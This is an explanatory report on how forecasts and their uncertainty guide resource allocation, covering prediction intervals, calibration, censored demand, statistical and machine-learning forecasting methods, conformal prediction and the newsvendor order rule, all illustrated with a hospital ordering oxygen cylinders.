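# How forecasts and their uncertainty inform the allocation of scarce resources

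## What a forecast tells a planner

Many organisations must set resources aside before they know how much they will need. Hospitals staff beds, shops order stock, grid operators hold power stations in reserve and aid agencies position food and cash, usually based on a forecast made days or months earlier. The study of how to do this well draws on statistics, meteorology, public health and operations research (the mathematics of running organisations), and much of it concerns forecast errors. Almost every forecast is wrong by some amount, and a planner who knows how large the errors usually are can hold a margin to match, rather than picking one by feel from a single best guess.

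A hospital supply manager might order oxygen cylinders each Friday for the week ahead, from a supplier that makes no midweek deliveries. Staff must ration oxygen or move patients if the order is too small, and the hospital pays rent on unused cylinders if it is too large.

Every case of this kind has four steps: data, forecast, decision rule and result. The manager's data are the weekly records of cylinders used. A statistical model, a person or a mix of the two uses these records to forecast next week's demand. A decision rule, such as "order the forecast plus a tenth" or "order enough to meet demand in four weeks out of five", turns the forecast into an order. The result is the number of cylinders short or left over that week.

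Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, formalize the same chain for hospital supplies. They find the action with the lowest expected loss under a forecast, then score the forecast by the loss that action leads to once the need is known. They assume that allocating supplies does not change the need for them, which suits oxygen, beds and ventilators but not vaccines, which reduce the number of people who fall ill.

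Each step can fail on its own. The records understate demand in any week when the cylinders ran out, and a planner can apply a poor rule to a good forecast. People also confuse the forecast with the decision. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes a firm that expects to sell 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 and orders 120,000 from the manufacturer. The chapter treats all three numbers as sensible, but only the 100,000 is a forecast.

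### One forecast, several readings

Suppose the manager's forecast of next week's demand is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 cylinders and a standard deviation of 20. This is a **predictive distribution**, which assigns probabilities to the possible levels of demand. A **point forecast** is a single number that summarizes the distribution, usually the mean or the median, and here both are 100. If she orders 100 cylinders, the hospital runs short in about half of all weeks.

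A **quantile** is the value that demand will stay at or below with a stated probability. For a normal distribution, the 0.8 quantile is the mean plus 0.84 standard deviations. With a mean of 100 cylinders and a standard deviation of 20, that is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 cylinders, and an order of that size covers the week's demand four weeks in five. A **prediction interval** is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its ends are quantiles.

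| Reading of the same forecast | Cylinders |
| --- | --- |
| Point forecast (mean and median) | 100 |
| 0.8 quantile | 117 |
| 0.9 quantile | 126 |
| 50% prediction interval | 87 to 113 |
| 80% prediction interval | 74 to 126 |
| 95% prediction interval | 61 to 139 |

The upper end of an 80% interval is the 0.9 quantile, because the interval leaves out a tenth of the probability on each side. Confusing the interval's percentage with the quantile level is a common mistake, according to a tutorial for an open-source forecasting library (sktime, 2022). A manager who wants enough oxygen in nine weeks out of ten should order 126, the top of the 80% interval. If she orders 133, the top of the 90% interval, she covers nineteen weeks out of twenty.

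The full distribution is useful because different users need different numbers from it. If the hospital canteen had the same distribution of demand for fresh meals and threw away whatever it did not sell, its manager would choose a lower quantile than the one for oxygen. The choice of quantile depends on how bad a shortage is relative to a surplus, which the forecaster need not know. Wilks, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, argues that the probabilistic format is essential because it keeps the forecaster's job separate from the decision maker's.

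### Calibration and sharpness

Past forecasts and outcomes show whether a range's "95%" label is right. **Coverage** is the share of past outcomes that fell inside the intervals issued for them, and **calibration** is the wider agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a calibrated method as one for which events with a stated probability p occur with relative frequency p.

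Twenty weeks of records may be too few to check whether a forecast's 95% intervals are sound. Sound intervals should miss about once in that time. But if the weeks are independent, intervals that really cover only 85% of outcomes will also miss no more than once about 18% of the time.

**Sharpness** describes how narrow a forecast's intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. The manager can therefore see on Friday how sharp a forecast is, but she has to wait for outcomes to judge its calibration. Gneiting and his co-authors advise forecasters to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

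They support this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts in which two forecasters pass the standard calibration check. One sees the current conditions and issues the true distribution each time. The other ignores them and always issues the same long-run distribution, like a weather service that gives the seasonal average every day.

In the oxygen example, suppose half the variance in weekly demand comes from something visible on Friday, such as the number of patients already on the respiratory ward. A forecaster who ignores the ward issues the same curve every week, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. A forecaster who counts the patients issues a curve whose mean changes from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 14. Both forecasters' 95% intervals have the right coverage over a year, but the first forecaster's are 78 cylinders wide and the second's are 55.

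With the fixed curve, the manager orders 117 every week. With the moving one, she orders 92 when the centre is at 80 and 132 when it is at 120. The standing order of 117 covers demand in 80% of weeks over the year, but when the centre is at 120, the probability that it covers demand is only about 41%. A forecast that is calibrated on average can therefore still leave her short in busy weeks.

Narrow intervals help only if they reflect the true uncertainty. If a forecaster simply halved the standard deviation to 10, the manager would order 108, expecting to cover demand in 80% of weeks, but the order would cover it in about 66%.

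### What the interval does not say

The range from 61 to 139 is for next week's demand, not average demand. A confidence interval for average demand is much narrower. If the manager had 100 comparable past weeks, the 95% confidence interval for mean demand would run from about 96 to 104, and next week's demand would fall inside it only about 16% of the time. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers the term "prediction interval" for the first kind of range, partly to distinguish it from the second, since other writers had called both confidence intervals.

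Demand can fall outside the interval, so its ends are not the best and worst cases. *Choice under uncertainty* loosely describes an interval as running from a best case to a worst case, though it adds that reality may still fall outside. Under the manager's forecast, demand exceeds 139 in one week out of 40, and the interval doesn't show how far above 139 it may go. Chatfield warns that if a planner uses a separate 95% interval for each month of a year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. If the months were independent, that chance would be about 46%, and the chance of at least one month above the upper end would be about 26%. Real months are rarely independent, so the exact figures need a model of how they move together, but a hospital that stocks to the top of the interval all year could still plausibly run out at least once.

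The two ends of the interval also don't show how likely each level between them is. If demand follows a normal curve, it has about a 68% chance of falling between 80 and 120, and its 0.8 quantile is 117. A flat distribution, in which every level from about 59 to 141 is equally likely, has the same 95% interval, but its 0.8 quantile is 125. Two planners with the same interval and the same rule would therefore place different orders if one assumed a normal curve and the other a flat distribution. Chatfield notes that some models produce distributions with two peaks. This might happen if next week brings either an outbreak or an ordinary week, and the middle of the range can then be the least likely part of it.

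Planners often object that a 95% interval is too wide to be useful. The textbook suggests drawing several intervals together as a "fan" of shaded bands, which shows that outcomes near the centre are more likely than those near the edges. Chatfield mentions a proposal to issue 50% intervals instead, which are less affected when the model's assumptions fail, but he doubts that users want a range that will miss the outcome half the time. A wide interval is awkward to use, but a planner who has only a point forecast faces the same uncertainty without seeing it.

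The most serious limit of a forecast interval is that it reflects only the uncertainty its model represents, and the usual formula treats the fitted model as if it were true. For example, the sktime tutorial forecasts the same monthly airline passenger series, which runs from 1949 to 1960, with two methods and computes 90% intervals for each. For March 1961, a basic statistical model at its default settings, which include no yearly cycle, gives a range of 324 to 508, while a method set up with a twelve-month cycle gives 460 to 522. Neither interval shows that another reasonable analyst would have given a different range.

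Chatfield recounts a case from Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), in which ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 price of oil. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, which is the only part analysts normally count.

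A model can also fit the past better than it will predict the future. Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to the airline series and found that the errors on held-back data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the errors on the data used for fitting. If the hospital manager's standard deviation were likewise 40 instead of 20, the interval from 61 to 139 would hold about 67% of outcomes instead of 95%, and her order of 117 would cover demand in about two weeks out of three.

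### Quality and value

This report has so far judged forecasts by how well they match what happened, but a planner cares about the benefit of using them. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three kinds of goodness in weather forecasts. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they issue. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the additional benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

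Consistency affects allocation directly. A forecaster who fears blame for shortages may raise a forecast of 100 to 120. The manager, who thinks the forecast is honest, then adds her own margin, and the hospital pays for both margins.

A forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happens, can differ from its value, or how much it helps someone make a decision. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the website of a working group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but of little use to anyone. It also describes a forecast that puts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. This forecast would score poorly on standard measures, though a forecaster writing a public warning might find it very useful. I suspect it would be less useful to a repair crew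 choosing which town to drive to, because a forecast's value depends on who is using it to make a decision.

The oxygen order also shows the gap between a forecast's quality and its value. Suppose the supplier rents cylinders only in racks of 60, and the manager rounds the 0.8 quantile up to whole racks. If a sharper forecast lowers the quantile from 117 to 105, she still orders two racks. If it lowers the quantile from 122 to 119, she orders two racks instead of three. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes the general point that a large improvement in quality may add no value, while a small one may add a good deal. Murphy also warned that better quality may not even consistently lead to greater value unless one accounts for the many facets of quality, because a forecast can improve on one measure and serve a particular user worse.

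The effect of a forecast error also depends on the decision. Gerding and colleagues show that when a fixed supply is divided among several regions, a forecast that doubles the expected need everywhere can lead to the same division as one with the right totals. A buyer who used the doubled forecast to decide how much to order would order far too much.

A forecast's value also depends on a baseline, because Murphy's definition counts only the improvement over what the manager would have done without it. If she already orders 117 cylinders out of habit, a forecast whose 0.8 quantile is 117 gains her nothing that week, however accurate it is. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions. *Wind Energy* (2013), a review of wind-power forecasting, found it unclear how better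 scores would lead to added value for decision makers, especially those who use the forecasts sub-optimally. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, concluded that theory could contribute little here and that forecasters would have to measure value empirically, in closer contact with their users.

Each kind of evidence covers only part of the path from forecast to decision to result. Theory identifies the best order if the forecast is right, but cannot establish that any actual forecast is right. Tests on past data can show whether forecast intervals contained the actual outcomes, but they involve no decisions. Simulated decisions provide estimates of the losses from forecast errors, assuming planners follow the rule. Laboratory experiments show how people handle uncertainty in artificial tasks. Randomised field trials can show that a forecast changed results,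 though only in the places that took part. Operating records and surveys describe what organisations do, but rarely show what would have happened without the forecast.

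## How forecasts and their intervals are made

Forecasters can produce a bell curve like the oxygen manager's in many ways, from copying last week's figure to running neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. Every method must use past data to estimate a centre for next week's demand and how far demand may land from that centre.

### Inputs

Nearly every method starts from past values of the series, which for the manager means two or three years of weekly cylinder use. She might add the calendar, prices, the weather or the number of patients on the respiratory ward. In *t0*, a report on a family of forecasting models, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) separate such inputs by when a planner learns their values. A planner already knows next month's holidays and promotions, but knows the ward count only up to today. Next week's temperature falls between the two, because the planner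 has only a forecast of it. If an analyst fits a model to actual temperatures and then runs it on forecast ones, its errors on past data will look smaller than its errors in use.

Some records change after the first report. Suppose a tenth of each week's cylinder use reaches the hospital's database late. If last week's entry is 108, the final figure will be about 120, and a forecast that starts from 108 will be too low. If the manager saves a dated copy of the database each week, analysts can measure how much recent entries usually grow, correct for it, and test each forecasting method on the numbers that were available at the time.

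### Demand that the records miss

Statisticians call demand **censored** when a shortage hides part of it from the records. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry in an inventory contest, which used three years of weekly sales for 599 store-product pairs. About 10.6% of the weekly records were marked as out of stock, and all of these showed zero sales. A model fitted to these zeros would underestimate demand, so Szabłowski treated them as missing values.

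This remedy suits a record that contains no information about demand, but it works badly when stock runs out partway through the week. Suppose the manager orders 117 cylinders every week, so recorded use can never exceed 117. True demand averages 100, but recorded use averages about 98. If she deletes the weeks in which cylinders ran out, she deletes the busiest fifth, and the average of the rest is only 93. She does better to keep those weeks and use censored regression, which treats their demand as "at least 117". Szabłowski suggests this method as a possible improvement. The hospital could also log unmet requests, such as patients moved for lack of oxygen.

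Censoring gets worse over time if nobody corrects it, because each order limits the recorded use that the next forecast is based on. Suppose the manager treats recorded use as true demand, fits a new bell curve and orders its 0.8 quantile. Recorded use has a lower average than true demand and varies less, so her order drops from 117 to 112. The smaller order caps recorded use in more weeks, so the next order is smaller still. If she keeps repeating this, with a long run of records each time, the order settles at about 106, which covers demand in roughly 63% of weeks instead of 80%, even though true demand has not changed. She can't see the problem in the usage records, because recorded use can never exceed the order.

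One remedy for this feedback is to order well above the forecast in a few randomly chosen weeks and use those weeks to measure true demand, though this leaves some surplus cylinders. Allocation can also create feedback by changing the need itself, as it does with vaccines. If an agency sends vaccines to the districts with the highest forecast case counts, a model fitted to the later counts will underestimate how many cases would occur without vaccines. The agency can record deliveries alongside outcomes and include them as a model input, but this works well only if otherwise similar districts received different amounts.

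### Simple rules and where they get a margin

The simplest rule forecasts that next week will repeat last week. Other common rules take the same week of last year and add a percentage for growth, or average the last several weeks. None of these rules comes with a margin of error. A planner can get one by applying the rule to past weeks and measuring the spread of its errors.

If weekly demand varies independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the last-value rule's errors have a standard deviation of about 28, because each forecast also contains last week's random variation. An eight-week average reduces that to about 21, but it would lag for weeks if demand moved to a new level. A test of "last year plus 5%" should use the percentages that planners chose at the time. If the analyst picks the 5% with hindsight, the margin leaves out the error in guessing the growth rate.

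Experts often switch between forecasting methods according to what a series looks like. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) tried to write that skill down as 99 if-then rules, drawing on recordings they made of five forecasting experts thinking aloud about six series. The rules weight four extrapolations (the last value, a straight line through the whole history, and two methods that follow recent trends) according to 18 features of the series. For example, one rule puts more weight on the last value if the recent pattern looks suspicious.

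Analysts also use what they know about the subject. Collopy and Armstrong judged from a plot of General Motors data that something unusual had happened in 1970, the last year of data. They learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales. Adjusting that point and flagging it as unusual changed the forecast considerably.

On 90 annual series, the rules had a median percentage error 13% lower than an equal-weight average of the four methods one year ahead, and 42% lower six years ahead. These gains seem to depend heavily on the analyst's knowledge. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) report that the rules did no better than equal weights on the 22 series where the analysts couldn't say whether outside forces were pushing the series up or down. In a later competition with 3,003 series and almost no subject knowledge, the rules helped with annual data but not with quarterly or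 monthly data. A hospital that plans by the week therefore has little reason to expect a 42% reduction in error.

The chapter also reports that when a series has been trending against the direction its known causes imply, the outcome tends to fall outside the prediction interval on the side those causes point to. A planner who expects this should widen the interval on that side instead of adding the same margin to both.

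A **trigger** is a threshold, agreed in advance, that releases money or supplies when a forecast crosses it. Aid agencies use triggers for floods and droughts. Suppose the hospital opens a reserve store when it expects to need more than 130 cylinders. If staff compare only the point forecast with 130, the store opens when the chance of exceeding 130 reaches 50%. If they agree to open it at a 30% chance, and the standard deviation is 20, it opens once the mean reaches about 120. Planners set the margin for error by choosing this probability. A lower one brings more false alarms and fewer missed surges, and planners can count both in past data. Other triggers use an observation instead of a forecast, such as two weeks of rising admissions. Planners can then add a margin only by setting the threshold earlier or lower.

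### Statistical models

*A simple example*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, asks why a moving average should give 15 recent observations equal weight and ignore everything older. **Simple exponential smoothing** uses all the data, with weights that shrink steadily with age. After each week, the forecaster updates an estimate of the current level:

new level = α × this week's demand + (1 − α) × old level

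The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. If the old level is 100, demand is 120 and α is 0.3, the new level is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106. The new level is the forecast for next week and every week after it.

The recursion produces only a point forecast. To get an interval, OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a section of an online textbook, adds a model of how the data arise. Demand each week equals the previous level plus a random shock with standard deviation σ, and a share α of each shock stays in the level for good. Demand h weeks ahead is then today's level, plus α times each of the h − 1 shocks before that week, plus that week's own shock. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to

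σ² × [1 + (h − 1) × α²]

With σ = 20, the 95% interval extends this many cylinders on each side of the forecast:

| α | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 12 weeks ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the level never moves) | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 44 | 55 |
| 1 (the last-value rule) | 39 | 78 | 136 |

All three rows agree one week ahead but differ widely twelve weeks ahead. A forecaster who estimates α badly could therefore have sound intervals for the next week and very poor ones for the next quarter.

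Related models add a trend and a seasonal pattern. For models with no convenient formula for the interval, *Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, another textbook chapter, recommends simulating many random futures from the fitted model and taking quantiles of the results.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the other classic family. It predicts the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing each value with its change from the previous period to remove a trend. Its intervals also come from the size of past shocks and how much of each one carries forward.

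Both families do quite badly on products that rarely sell. About 43% of the weekly records in Szabłowski's data show zero sales. Croston's 1972 method separately smooths the size of the non-zero demands and the gap between them, then divides the size by the gap. If a workshop needs six of a spare part about once every four weeks, the forecast is 1.5 per week. Weekly demand is never 1.5, so a bell curve around that number would mislead the planner. A distribution with a large probability at zero and the rest near six would be more useful.

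### Machine learning

Classical methods usually fit one series at a time. A **global model** uses one set of parameters for many series, so products with short histories can benefit from patterns in others. Szabłowski put all 599 series in one table, with a row for each product and week and columns for features such as sales from recent weeks and a year earlier, moving averages, and the week of the year. Szabłowski divided each series by its typical yearly sales so that large sellers wouldn't dominate the fit, and gave the most recent year twice the weight of the year before it.

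Szabłowski's model was a set of **gradient-boosted trees**, small decision trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Boosted trees took the top places in a large retail forecasting competition in 2020, and Meyer and colleagues describe them as a standard choice until recently. Szabłowski's trees produced only point forecasts, with a safety buffer added afterwards that grew with the square root of the forecast.

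An analyst can also fit trees, or almost any other model, to a quantile directly. **Quantile regression** does this by changing the penalty for errors. For a quantile level q, a forecast Q and an outcome y, the penalty, known as the pinball loss, is

- q × (y − Q) if the outcome is above the forecast,
- (1 − q) × (Q − y) if it is below.

At q = 0.8, the loss is 8 for a forecast that is 10 cylinders too low and 2 for one that is 10 too high. Raising the forecast Q by one cylinder reduces the loss by 0.8 in every week when demand is above Q and adds 0.2 in every week when demand is below it. These effects balance when demand exceeds Q in one week out of five, so the best Q is the 0.8 quantile. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it has few informative observations at extreme levels, because demand exceeds the 0.99 quantile in only about one week in a hundred.

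Neural networks can forecast whole distributions. DeepAR, an influential example, outputs the parameters of a distribution for each future step and draws sample paths from them. The modeler must choose the family of distributions beforehand, and if the data have heavier tails than that family, the intervals will be too narrow at the extremes.

**Time-series foundation models** are networks trained once on a large and varied collection of series, which can then forecast a new series without more training. By September 2026, the best of them beat tuned, task-specific models on public benchmarks, according to Meyer and colleagues. Meyer's group released two models, with 102 million and 256 million parameters. In a test on 29 months of hourly Texas electricity prices, both cut the average absolute error by 38% relative to a weak baseline that repeats earlier prices.

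Most foundation models still use only the history of a single series. When Meyer and colleagues gave their smaller model inputs with known future values, such as promotions, its skill (the improvement over a simple seasonal baseline) rose by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks. Inputs with only past values known added 2.7 points. This suggests that a schedule of planned operations might improve the oxygen forecast more than past ward counts would, depending on how much oxygen those operations use.

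A hospital probably shouldn't rely on a time series foundation model without testing it first. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* that the initial training is often not enough for reliable use, because local data can differ from the training data in noise, time scale or inputs. They review methods that retrain part of the model on local data, supply similar past cases as extra input, combine several models or correct the output.

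### Building an interval from ten past errors

**Split conformal prediction** can put an interval around any point forecast, whatever method produced it. The manager first fits her model on older data. She then uses it to forecast ten later weeks that played no part in the fitting, and compares the results with demand:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
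| Forecast | 96 | 102 | 110 | 98 | 95 | 104 | 112 | 101 | 99 | 97 |
| Demand | 107 | 99 | 84 | 115 | 100 | 148 | 98 | 122 | 91 | 128 |
| Size of error | 11 | 3 | 26 | 17 | 5 | 44 | 14 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Next she sorts the errors by size: 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21, 26, 31, 44. For an 80% interval she adds one to the number of errors, multiplies the result by 0.8 to get 8.8, and rounds up to 9. The ninth error is 31, so if the forecast for next week is 100, the interval runs from 69 to 131.

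The rule adds one to the number of past errors because next week's error also takes a place in the ranking. If that error is like the other ten, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places, so the chance that it is no larger than the ninth past error is 9 in 11, or 82%. If she had used the eighth error, the chance would have been only 73%. For a 90% interval she needs the tenth error, and the interval runs from 56 to 144. She cannot build a finite 95% interval from ten errors, because the rule requires the eleventh, and she would need at least 19 past errors to do so.

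The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the eleven errors would not change how probable they are. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve. But a winter outbreak breaks the assumption, because errors from a quiet autumn are a poor guide to errors in a surge. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 22, a margin of 31 would cover about 84% of outcomes. If the standard deviation then doubled, the same margin would cover only about 52%. Using only recent errors, or only those from past winters, makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer errors to work with. The manager also needs a separate list of errors for each horizon, such as four weeks ahead, because errors differ between horizons.

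Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the interval as a whole, not to each end separately. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, stress that conformal methods guarantee coverage but do not give the probability of an event. All the misses might fall above 131, so the manager cannot assume that the top of this 80% interval is the 0.9 quantile, as it would be for her bell curve. If she needs an upper limit for an order, she can rank the errors with their signs (demand minus forecast) and take the ninth. Here that is also 31, so an order of 131 has at least an 80% chance of covering demand.

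### What each form of output can answer

Perez-Diaz and colleagues sort forecasts into point forecasts, quantile forecasts, parametric forecasts and sampled paths. The first three describe each future step separately. A parametric forecast gives each step a full distribution, such as the manager's bell curve. A sampled path is a possible future that runs through all the steps.

| Planning question | Point | Quantiles or parametric | Sampled paths |
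| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much covers next week with 80% probability? | Only with past errors added | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is demand above 130 next week? | No | Yes, if 130 lies within the forecast quantiles | Yes |
| How much will two weeks need in total? | Expected total only | Only with an assumption linking the weeks | Yes |
| When will demand first pass 130? | A single date, with no probability | Only with an assumption linking the weeks | Yes |

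One study classified 53 published models, most of them foundation models, by the richest output each offered in its original form. Of these, 28 gave only point forecasts, 7 gave quantiles, 7 gave parametric distributions and 11 gave sampled paths. Meyer and colleagues report that most foundation models now produce quantiles, which take less computation than sampled paths. The Chronos family moved from sampled paths to quantiles, and its developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts. However, a planner who needs a range for the total over several weeks can get it by adding up the weeks in each sampled path, but not by adding up separate weekly quantiles.

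Suppose the supplier closes for a holiday and the manager must order for two weeks at once. Her forecast for each week is the usual bell curve, with an 80% interval from 74 to 126. The total has a mean of 200, but its spread depends on how the two weeks move together:

| Relation between the weeks | 80% interval for the total | 0.8 quantile of the total | Chance that at least one week exceeds 126 |
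| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly opposite | 200 to 200 | 200 | 20% |
| Independent | 164 to 236 | 224 | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 156 to 244 | 229 | 17% |
| Identical | 149 to 251 | 234 | 10% |

The weekly intervals are the same in every row, but adding their ends together gives the right interval for the two-week total only in the last row, where the two weeks always rise and fall together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that forecasts for separate steps cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on several steps. The error can go in either direction. If demand tends to persist, a manager who assumes the weeks are independent will order too little for the fortnight but overestimate the chance that at least one week goes above 126.

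Some models make their own assumptions about how errors in different weeks are related. In simple exponential smoothing, a share α of the first week's shock carries into the second week, so the error in the two-week total is (1 + α) times the first shock plus the second. With α = 0.3 and σ = 20, this error has a standard deviation of about 33, and the 80% interval for the total runs from 158 to 242. With sampled paths, the manager adds the two weeks within each path and takes the 80th percentile of the totals. The accuracy of her answer then depends on how well the paths capture the relationship between the weeks.

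If she has only weekly quantiles, she can join them with a copula, a function that specifies how demand in different weeks moves together. She has to estimate the copula from past data and can't check it against the weekly forecasts. It may be simpler to add up past demand in two-week blocks and forecast those totals directly, though this leaves her with half as many observations.

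## Choosing one quantity under uncertainty

The oxygen manager must choose how many cylinders to order for next week, using a forecast curve with a mean of 100 cylinders and a standard deviation of 20. Operations researchers call this the **newsvendor problem**, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy, and who loses sales if he buys too few and throws away the unsold copies if he buys too many.

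The best order quantity depends on the **surplus cost**, which is the loss from each unit too many, and the **shortage cost**, which is the loss from each unit too few. Suppose each unused cylinder costs the hospital 1 in weekly rent, and each missing cylinder costs it 4 in staff time and patient transfers.

### The value of one more cylinder

Suppose the manager has pencilled in Q cylinders and wonders about adding one. If demand turns out to be Q or less, the extra cylinder stands unused and costs 1. If demand is above Q, it prevents a shortage and saves 4. Writing F(Q) for the probability that demand is at most Q, the expected gain from the extra cylinder is

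4 × (1 − F(Q)) − 1 × F(Q)

At Q = 100 the gain is 1.5, so she should add it. At 110 the next cylinder still gains 0.54 on average, but at 126 it loses 0.52. The gain reaches zero where F(Q) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which is the 0.8 quantile, or about 117 cylinders. In general, the best order is the quantile at the **target quantile level**:

shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Edgeworth used a version of this idea in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for unpredictable withdrawals. The modern treatment grew out of work for the US Navy that Arrow, Harris and Marschak published in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951). They began with demand known in advance, then solved one-period and many-period models in which demand is random with a known distribution.

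The table gives the average result of several orders under the manager's curve.

| Order | Average number short | Average number left over | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (the mean) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 |
| 110 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 29.8 |
| 117 (0.8 quantile) | 2.2 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| 126 (0.9 quantile) | 0.9 | 26.9 | 30.6 |
| 139 (top of the 95% interval) | 0.2 | 39.2 | 40.0 |

Ordering the top of the 95% interval can cost as much as ignoring uncertainty. That quantity is the 0.975 quantile, so it is the best order only if each unit short costs 39 times as much as each unit left over, since 39/(39 + 1) = 0.975. This may be right for some medical supplies, but a planner who orders the top of the interval because it feels safe has assumed that ratio without checking it.

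A small error in the order adds little to the expected cost, but a large one adds much more. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives a short derivation of this. The extra cost of a wrong order equals the sum of the two costs times the area between the curve F and the target level, measured from the best order to the actual one. That area is small near the best order. Ordering 10 cylinders too many raises the expected cost from 28 to 31, and ordering 20 too many raises it to 38.

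Ordering 20 too few also costs more than ordering 20 too many (45 against 38). Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, prove that ordering too few costs more than ordering too many by the same amount for any symmetric, single-peaked demand curve when the target level is above one half, and that the reverse holds below one half. A manager who is unsure of the best order should therefore err toward ordering more oxygen, while her colleague in the canteen, who throws away unsold meals, should probably err toward ordering fewer meals.

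The formula can also be used to calculate the value of a better forecast. If demand is normally distributed, the lowest achievable expected cost is proportional to the standard deviation. If counting the patients on the respiratory ward cuts the standard deviation from 20 to about 14, the expected cost falls from 28 to 20, so the count is worth making if it costs less than 8 a week.

### Safety stock

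Many firms apply the same rule by ordering the forecast plus a **safety stock**, which they calculate as a multiplier times the standard deviation of the forecast error. For a target level of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.84, which gives a safety stock of about 17 cylinders and the same order of 117.

The standard deviation has to cover demand over the whole time until the next delivery arrives. If the delivery is sometimes late, total demand during the wait depends on both the weekly rate and the length of the wait, and the usual formula adds the variances from the two. Suppose the wait averages one week with a standard deviation of 0.2 weeks. That adds (100 × 0.2)² = 400 to the 20² = 400 from weekly demand. The combined standard deviation is about 28, and the safety stock rises from 17 to 24.

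Planners often choose a "service level" directly instead of deriving it from costs. The term can mean either the share of weeks in which all demand is met or the share of total demand that is met. A 95% service level requires an order of 133 cylinders under the first meaning, including a safety stock of 33. Under the second, it requires only 107, including a safety stock of 7, because most shortages are small.

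The multiplier of 0.84 is right only for a normal distribution. For a product with skewed or infrequent demand, the planner does better to take the 0.8 quantile directly from the forecast distribution.

### Acting or not acting

Some decisions have no quantity to choose. The hospital either opens its reserve store or leaves it shut, and in the earlier trigger example staff agreed to open it at a 30% chance of needing more than 130 cylinders. This threshold can be calculated from the costs. Suppose opening the store costs 300 and would avoid a loss of 1,000 if demand passed 130. Opening is worthwhile on average when the probability times 1,000 is more than 300, so the probability must be above 30%. The **cost-loss rule** is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid.

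Under the usual forecast, the probability is about 7%, so the store stays shut. Only the loss that the reserve can prevent counts toward the threshold. If the reserve could prevent just 600 of the 1,000, the threshold would be 50%.

The newsvendor rule is the cost-loss rule applied to one cylinder at a time. Each extra cylinder costs 1 to rent whether or not anyone uses it. If the ward needs it that week, having it avoids a loss of 5, which is the shortage cost of 4 plus the rent of 1. She should add the cylinder whenever the probability that the ward needs it exceeds 1/5.

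### When the planner has only an interval

Forecasters often publish only a range. If the manager has just the 95% interval, from 61 to 139, she cannot read the 0.8 quantile from it. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about prediction sets, which leave the user to supply a strategy. A prediction set is a list or range of outcomes that should include the true one with a stated probability.

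One strategy is to make the worst loss inside the interval as small as possible. If she orders Q, the worst surplus comes when demand is 61 and the worst shortage when it is 139. The two losses balance when

1 × (Q − 61) = 4 × (139 − Q)

which gives Q of about 123.5. This is 0.8 times the upper end plus 0.2 times the lower end. Within the interval, she can then lose at most 63. An order of 117 could lose 89 and an order of 139 could lose 78.

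Under the bell curve, an order of 123.5 has an expected cost of about 29.4, only 5% above the minimum of 28. Hullman and her co-authors also list the strategy of treating every value in the set as equally likely and all others as impossible. It leads to the same order here, because the 0.8 quantile of a flat distribution from 61 to 139 is also 123.5. With either strategy, the manager orders a little more than she would under the bell curve, because she treats extreme weeks as more common than it implies.

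The extra cost depends on which interval the forecaster chose to publish:

| Interval | Order that minimises the worst loss inside it | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 115 | 28.1 |
| 95% | 123.5 | 29.4 |
| 99% | 131 | 33.5 |

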